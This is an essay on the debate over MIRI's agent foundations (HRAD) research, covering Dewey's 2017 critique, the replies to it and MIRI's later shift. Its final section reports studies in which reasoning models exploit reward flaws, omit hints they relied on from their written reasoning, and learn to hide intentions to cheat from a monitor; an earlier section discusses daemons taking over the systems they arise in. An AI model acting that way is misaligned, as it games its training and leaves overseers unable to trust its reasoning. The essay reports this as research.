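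Demski and Ngo both doubted that the theory would arrive in time to affect real systems. Demski worked on it anyway because he was so pessimistic about the alternatives. Much of their disagreement was about how bad those alternatives were, a question that research on decision theory cannot settle. Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the realism he criticised.

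### Would an ideal agent be safe from its own parts?

Even if designers found the core and put it at the top level, the system's parts might still take control. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method, yet Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside its hypotheses could manipulate it. Such beings are examples of daemons, processes that arise inside a larger system and pursue their own goals. Taylor wrote two posts on whether a better idealised method would avoid them.

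In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that works but carries robots serving their own values. She found it odd that an ideal agent would do better by thinking about aliens thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

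Her toy model shows how this could happen. A rocket design is a string of bits, and it works only if its hash, a scrambled string computed from it, starts with 100 zeros. The agent can easily check a design but would need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses to find a working one. The first bit of the design shows whether it is treacherous. The aliens know two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and send only the treacherous one. The agent puts more weight on getting a working rocket than on avoiding treachery, so it accepts the design.

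The aliens' power comes entirely from knowing something the agent does not. If the agent could see both designs, it would choose the honest one and ignore their message. Since it is running the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn everything they know. Taylor thought that an ideal agent might therefore escape daemons by taking account of every fact computed inside it. Logical induction does not do this, because its internal traders can know facts before the method as a whole does, and it learns them only through their trades. There might also be facts that an agent can learn most efficiently by simulating agents with other values whose thoughts it cannot read directly.

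In the second post, she concluded that this escape probably would not always work. She thought the most efficient agents would probably have daemons and spend some resources on a kind of immune system, much as whales need defences against cancer. Cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then fails to gather food, and any other animal that lived as whales do would also need such defences. Similarly, any daemons that took over an AI system would need protection from daemons of their own, so the need for protection would not by itself favour their goals over the original ones.

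The protection could require many more resources if each part of the agent has parts of its own to guard against. If ten nested levels each increased the total by 10%, the agent would need about 2.6 times the original resources. Taylor thought even the possibility of such compounding would make AI alignment harder to analyse formally. One commenter expected the extra resources to be manageable in practice, but thought the increase would rule out any proof that the design stays efficient as problems grow. Another doubted that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons, since the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

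These arguments are about idealised agents with vast computing power and give little evidence about how often daemons arise in trained networks. But they weaken the idea that good top-level reasoning would be enough, because the theory would also have to show how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole. The agenda came to include this problem as "subsystem alignment", which Rice and Manheim list among its topics.

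### Rice's formula for the dispute

In 2020, before his paper with Manheim, Issa Rice tried to work out what people would have to settle to agree on whether HRAD was the overwhelming priority in technical safety research. His formula combines the three stronger arguments for it as **A and (B or (C and D) or E)**, where the letters stand for these claims:

- **A:** safety research on machine learning is not promising.
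- **B:** even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align general AI.
- **C:** researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- **D:** people can use that precise theory to align general AI.
- **E:** researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

If A and B are true, the remaining questions don't need to be settled. If A is true, B is false, C is true and D is false, the answer depends entirely on E. If A is false, the case for HRAD as the overwhelming priority fails, regardless of what the theory can do. The 2022 version adds the condition that AI safety matters. It leaves out the most modest argument because that argument supports a weaker conclusion.

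The formula makes some disagreements easier to locate. Shah doubted B and C. John Wentworth, another researcher, was working towards E and expected it to be directly solvable. Kosoy thought E was too ambitious because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. Ngo's position fits the formula less well. He was very enthusiastic about reducing confusion and content with an imprecise theory, but he wanted the research to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Someone can therefore accept A and B and still think MIRI chose the wrong research. The formula has no term for this gap, which Taylor had conceded.

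A commenter raised another problem, that HRAD might be only one of several things people need to build aligned AI. The commenter suggested starting with the research that mainstream developers will finish anyway, finding the smallest addition that would make an aligned system possible, and asking which parts of that addition people can begin now. This seems a better test for a research agenda, because it does not require HRAD to solve the whole problem. The formula is also little help in deciding whether to fund some HRAD. Rice and Manheim found that most people in the debate favoured a mixture of approaches.

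### After 2017

MIRI began to change direction in 2017, the year Taylor posted her argument. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in early 2024 that MIRI had focused on agent foundations from 2013 and then, from 2017 to 2020, on "a new engineering-heavy set of alignment research directions". In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was referring to the work that began in 2017, not to HRAD. MIRI continued to support its agent foundations team on a smaller scale.

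In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it had become more doubtful that alignment research could succeed in time without such a halt. In *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team. It had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

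MIRI's stated reason was the pace of AI progress, not a discovery that the theory was mistaken. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee, giving a personal opinion and not MIRI's position, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency. That influence does not establish whether the ideas have made any AI system safer. A reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation seeking a pause would not also fund research to use the extra time.

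MIRI's research page, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, describes MIRI's current focus as "attempting to halt the development of increasingly general AI models". In August and September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* covered the limits of regulation based on training compute and ways to verify how people use computing power. In October, MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to engage on AI governance.

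Agent foundations research continues elsewhere. In April 2026, Kosoy posted a paper on sequence prediction, listed in the forum index *Agent foundations*. The research group Dovetail aims to understand the nature of AI agents through "foundational mathematics research" (*Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*). Researchers in the field still don't agree on what would count as success. Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, since powerful agents do not yet exist. He compared the field to early computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of computation without experiments.

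An anonymous critic replied that people and current AI models both exist, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that describes neither. The critic also suspected that computation was unusually easy to turn into neat mathematics. Another participant defended Altair's approach by pointing to Turing machines and information theory, which came largely from reasoning from first principles. When someone else compared the field to string theory, Altair answered that he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Experiments would then be relevant, at least for finding out whether the theory was wrong.

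## Daniel Dewey's critique and the replies to it

By early July 2017, Daniel Dewey had posted an assessment of HRAD, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), on a forum for effective altruists. He put the chance that HRAD would be very helpful at around 10%. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had already commented on a draft and disagreed with him and with one another. He thought some of his claims were very likely mistaken but didn't know which, and he published anyway so that others could respond to a fixed statement of his views.

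Dewey first set out the best case for HRAD that he could find. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make lots of mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first. He saw this as a case for basic science, which had often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. He and his colleagues had also tried to write more detailed cases, but these did not seem to capture MIRI's views and did not persuade them.

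This argument differs from Taylor's. Dewey never mentions her or her five steps, although MIRI had publicised her post in February. Taylor worried about one particular failure, in which good reasoning arises in a subsystem along with a goal of its own, and this could happen even if the designers implemented their training method perfectly. Dewey's argument is about mistakes of any kind, especially ones that nobody has thought of, and it would apply even to a system that did all its reasoning at the top level. An objection that refutes his argument may therefore not refute hers.

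Soares called Dewey's summary decent but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He meant early design choices that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He did not expect a safe system to be free of bugs. He thought a careful team would most likely fail because it couldn't build general AI at all, or because it could easily see that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

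Soares also gave less weight to unforeseen problems than Dewey had. When Dewey asked which foreseeable failures HRAD addressed, MIRI's answer included systems that mislead their programmers and objectives that match the intended ones only while a system is weak. These examples are closer to Taylor's concern than anything in Dewey's reconstruction. MIRI did not pair each research topic with a failure because it expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many such failures at once.

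Dewey agreed with MIRI that Solomonoff induction, AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless some description of what it was doing made them confident that it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would supply that description.

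### Whether a complete theory would apply

Dewey described HRAD as a "complete axiomatic approach". Its end result would be a set of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or the properties that follow from them are desirable. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. He expected that if HRAD were going to apply to advanced AI, some early results would apply to existing systems, particularly if the advanced systems resembled them.

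Dewey also worried that a practical system might be able to use the theory only through approximations that lost most of its desirable properties. The theory's concepts might also be a poor fit for practical systems. For example, someone could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its future inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network works or might fail. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

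Soares found the point about precedent reasonable. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as searching a tree of possibilities and penalising complexity. His examples of useful theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian arguments help machine learning researchers choose and justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. None of these examples is a complete description of an AI system, so they show that basic theory can be valuable to engineers but do not provide the precedent Dewey was looking for. Soares was unsure whether he and Dewey disagreed or had misunderstood each other.

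Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, suggested that the theory need not be complete. Programmers find it hard to write software in which several processes use the same data, because the processes can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state precise requirements, such as that any process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. They can then design the software to meet those requirements and check whether it does. Temporal logic doesn't help with the user interface or memory use, but it makes one difficult part of programming easier. HRAD might similarly give designers precise requirements for part of an AI system.

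Sotala's comparison with temporal logic is a better reply to the objection about completeness than to the one about applicability. Temporal logic works well because programmers can identify the processes and resources in their own code. A developer with a trained network would first have to find out which internal values correspond to the theory's terms, and this is hard for the kind of subsystem that worried Taylor.

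Dewey suggested testing the theory's usefulness on a system like AlphaGo, which already handles some logical uncertainty in practice, by seeing whether HRAD helps explain how such a system might fail. He said such attempts were the most likely thing to raise his confidence that the theory is useful. Nine years later, people in the field still disagree about how much the theory has to do with current AI. Richard Ngo, in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), is excited about agent foundations for aligning systems built from neural networks. In the discussion of his earlier retrospective, *What just happened?* (2026), an early contributor to the theory called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy but did not think it had much connection to the AI that companies are now developing.

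### Few advocates among AI researchers

Dewey also thought that a very promising research programme would have won more support from AI researchers. Some of them had taken up MIRI's other topics, such as how to specify human values and how to keep a system open to correction, so they were not ignoring MIRI. His strongest evidence was that Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had a low opinion of the research. He knew them well enough to be confident that poor communication did not explain their view.

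Dewey gave the best counterexample himself. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, largely because a few philosophers who had seriously studied it thought so. Yet few professional philosophers advocated it, which he attributed to social dynamics and communication difficulties. HRAD might lack advocates among AI researchers for the same reasons. Dewey thought it probably didn't, because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had examined HRAD closely and been impressed.

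Wei Dai questioned the choice of judges. All four advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and two of them worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also made a grant to OpenAI, apparently without asking anyone with the opposite leaning to criticise it. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four, replied that he was himself quite critical of deep learning and that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach before moving away from it. He agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. Given Christiano's history, the advisors are unlikely to have doubted MIRI's approach just because they were unfamiliar with it, though all four could still have overlooked the same thing.

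### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey's third objection was that a different line of research, which he called learning to reason from humans, looked better. It would train an AI system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, whereas most machine learning trains a system to get good results and leaves it to develop whatever reasoning produces them. Because people would train the reasoning directly, a very harmful decision could come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey thought the system could also learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks, and learn to consult them when it was in an unfamiliar situation or unsure whether people would approve.

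He based this largely on Christiano's work. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains one of the ideas with an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur takes the actions that he expects Hugh would rate highly, and Hugh seldom has to give a rating. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so he will miss an excellent chess move if Hugh cannot see why it is good.

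Christiano proposed getting around this limit by improving the overseer step by step. A person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI system to do it in milliseconds. Overseers can then use many copies of that system to help them judge harder work and train a better system, and the process repeats. Christiano used the term "capability amplification" for the part of the process that combines many small pieces of reasoning into something more capable. He did not think the system would need a perfect model of human judgement. He thought even a vague understanding of people would be enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed, and that a system that starts out roughly right would ask its users what to do instead of manipulating them.

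Wei Dai thought Christiano's approach was among the most promising available, but he worried that it looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. He also pointed out that during 2016 Christiano seemed to have found parts of it harder than he first expected. Dewey replied that he still found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid, even though Christiano was the only person making them. Steinhardt said he understood Christiano's approach better than MIRI's despite having spent less time on it.

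Competition was a more specific concern. If an overseer disapproves of a powerful but risky technique, a rival whose overseer does not care about safety can let its system use the technique and gain an advantage. Wei Dai thought HRAD might avoid this problem by drawing the whole field towards designs that people understand. Another commenter thought both approaches were very unlikely to produce safe systems that could keep up with unsafe ones, and expected large trade-offs between safety and performance to persist. Christiano wanted his systems to be competitive but did not think his approach required it. He argued that a fair comparison would be based on how hard it was to reach the same goal with each approach.

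Christiano's main reply was that MIRI's approach shares many of the problems facing his own. Solomonoff induction and logical induction can go wrong on new cases much as machine learning can, and MIRI would also need to break reasoning into small, trustworthy steps. MIRI's steps have to be simple enough for people to specify in advance, such as one step of logical deduction, while his could be anything a person can do in a short time. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on the shared problems before turning to decision theory or self-reference. Wei Dai accepted that conclusion but not all of the reasoning. He could not see how a theory of agents with well-defined goals would help people who do not know their own values to divide up a task.

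MIRI was much more pessimistic than Dewey about learning from humans. Christiano summed up the disagreement by saying that he gave his approach about even odds of working, while MIRI's answer was "obviously not". A commenter with a machine learning background suggested that people may be fairly safe because their computing power and information are limited, not because of how they reason. If so, a system that reasoned the same way with far greater resources might not be safe. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of his disagreements with MIRI remained "messy" and nobody had made them precise.

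### How Dewey reached 10%

Dewey attached four figures to these arguments:

- **25%** that HRAD will be applicable to early advanced AI systems.
- **20%** that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. This also takes account of the shortage of advocates.
- **75%** that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising.
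- **10%** that HRAD will be very helpful once he allows for that other research.

Dewey did not show how he combined his estimates. If HRAD matters only when the other research is not more promising, and the two questions are independent, the result is 20% × 25%, or 5%. His figure is 10%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

HRAD might still help when other research is more promising. If the two questions are independent, HRAD would have to help in a third of those cases for the total to be 10%, because 20% × (25% + 75% × ⅓) = 10%. Dewey allowed that learning from humans might need parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, though he thought this unlikely.

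Alternatively, the questions may be linked, because HRAD is most likely to matter if learned reasoning is unreliable, and learning from humans is then also less likely to succeed. Dewey wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD. To reach 10% this way, the chance that other research is not more promising would have to rise from 25% to 50% in the cases where HRAD would help by itself. He also raised the lowest credence he was willing to give because MIRI was optimistic. He trusted its researchers' judgement on AI risk and thought it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

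The 20% and 10% figures both assume that HRAD reaches a high level of maturity. The theory may never mature or may come too late, so the chance that funding the research will lead to safer AI is lower than 10%.

### The case for funding it anyway

A 10% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI is large, and few other funders or researchers were likely to support HRAD. MIRI could also expand its work with money alone, whereas most technical safety grants took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But Dewey expected most of the value of current grants to come from bringing more people into the field, and HRAD had attracted few AI researchers. He wanted enough HRAD research to continue for people to find out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

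In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes as by far its largest contribution to date. The grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, provided MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy increased its support mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). It had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

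The review came from an expert who had looked closely and was impressed, which was some of what Dewey had found missing in July. But it was one person's view of one result, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given the balance of the advisors' opinions. It now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is compatible with Dewey's 10%. The grant was also for MIRI in general, which had already begun moving into other kinds of research that year, so it is weak evidence of confidence in HRAD.

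An academic in the philosophy of science criticised the grant decision in a forum post. She had asked Open Philanthropy how it evaluated the grant, and it replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She thought a panel of experts should judge a grant of this size, and noted that the logical induction paper had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A defender answered that funders who look for unusual opportunities cannot always justify them in writing, and that no established group of experts existed for this kind of work.

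The defender's point about expertise was reasonable, but the criticism of secrecy is stronger. Open Philanthropy had published a summary of the unfavourable reviews in 2016, whereas the most important new evidence a year later was favourable and outsiders could not examine it.

### Whether approved reasoning is the real reasoning

Dewey's preferred alternative does not clearly solve the problem that worried Taylor. A network that learns to produce steps people approve of is itself a subsystem in her sense. Checking the steps is a strong safeguard if they produce the network's decisions. But if the decisions come from other processes inside the network, people may approve every step and still miss the reason for a decision.

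Dewey's argument assumes that people can become confident that the system is learning to reason in approved ways, which is difficult. He acknowledged that researchers had done very little work on whether learned reasoning could be made reliable in systems much more powerful than people. Christiano hoped to make progress by looking inside opaque models, training them on deliberately difficult cases, or acting only when several models agreed. Even if the system does reason in approved ways, that might not be enough. Ngo broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of alignment in how the separate pieces of reasoning interact.

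Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and by the time of his interview with Filan (2021) he had moved to the Alignment Research Center. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread more widely than any other method from this line of work. People compare a model's answers, and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Ngo traces the method from simple behaviours in toy environments to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. OpenAI used the same techniques in ChatGPT. Ngo thinks a developer who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. Christiano has defended the work and does not think human feedback was very important to ChatGPT's success.

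This is only a partial test of Dewey's proposal, because people were mostly judging answers and not the reasoning behind them. The results are still better than Taylor's argument might lead one to expect. Researchers at Anthropic write that leading models generally behave well even on unusual prompts unlike those in their training, possibly because the models have adopted the character of a helpful assistant, which brings good default behaviour with it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which sets out its author's intuitions, similarly describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. As with o3, however, good behaviour does not show what a model is trying to achieve.

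Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, allow a more direct test. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2%.

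A person who approved those explanations would often have approved an incomplete account of why the model gave its answer. However, the result may not carry over fully to long tasks, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down but may need to write out a complicated plan in order to follow it.

An experiment at OpenAI came closer to what Dewey had in mind, because it trained the written reasoning itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks and often stated this intention in its reasoning. A second model that read this reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers also penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it eventually learned to leave its intentions out while continuing to cheat.

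Dewey had expected that if designers lacked some important understanding, systems too weak to cause a catastrophe would show at least a few informative failures. Hidden cheating is one such failure, and alignment researchers noticed it, as he had hoped. He also hoped they would recognise whether the remedy was the kind of theory MIRI wanted, but neither experiment tests that.
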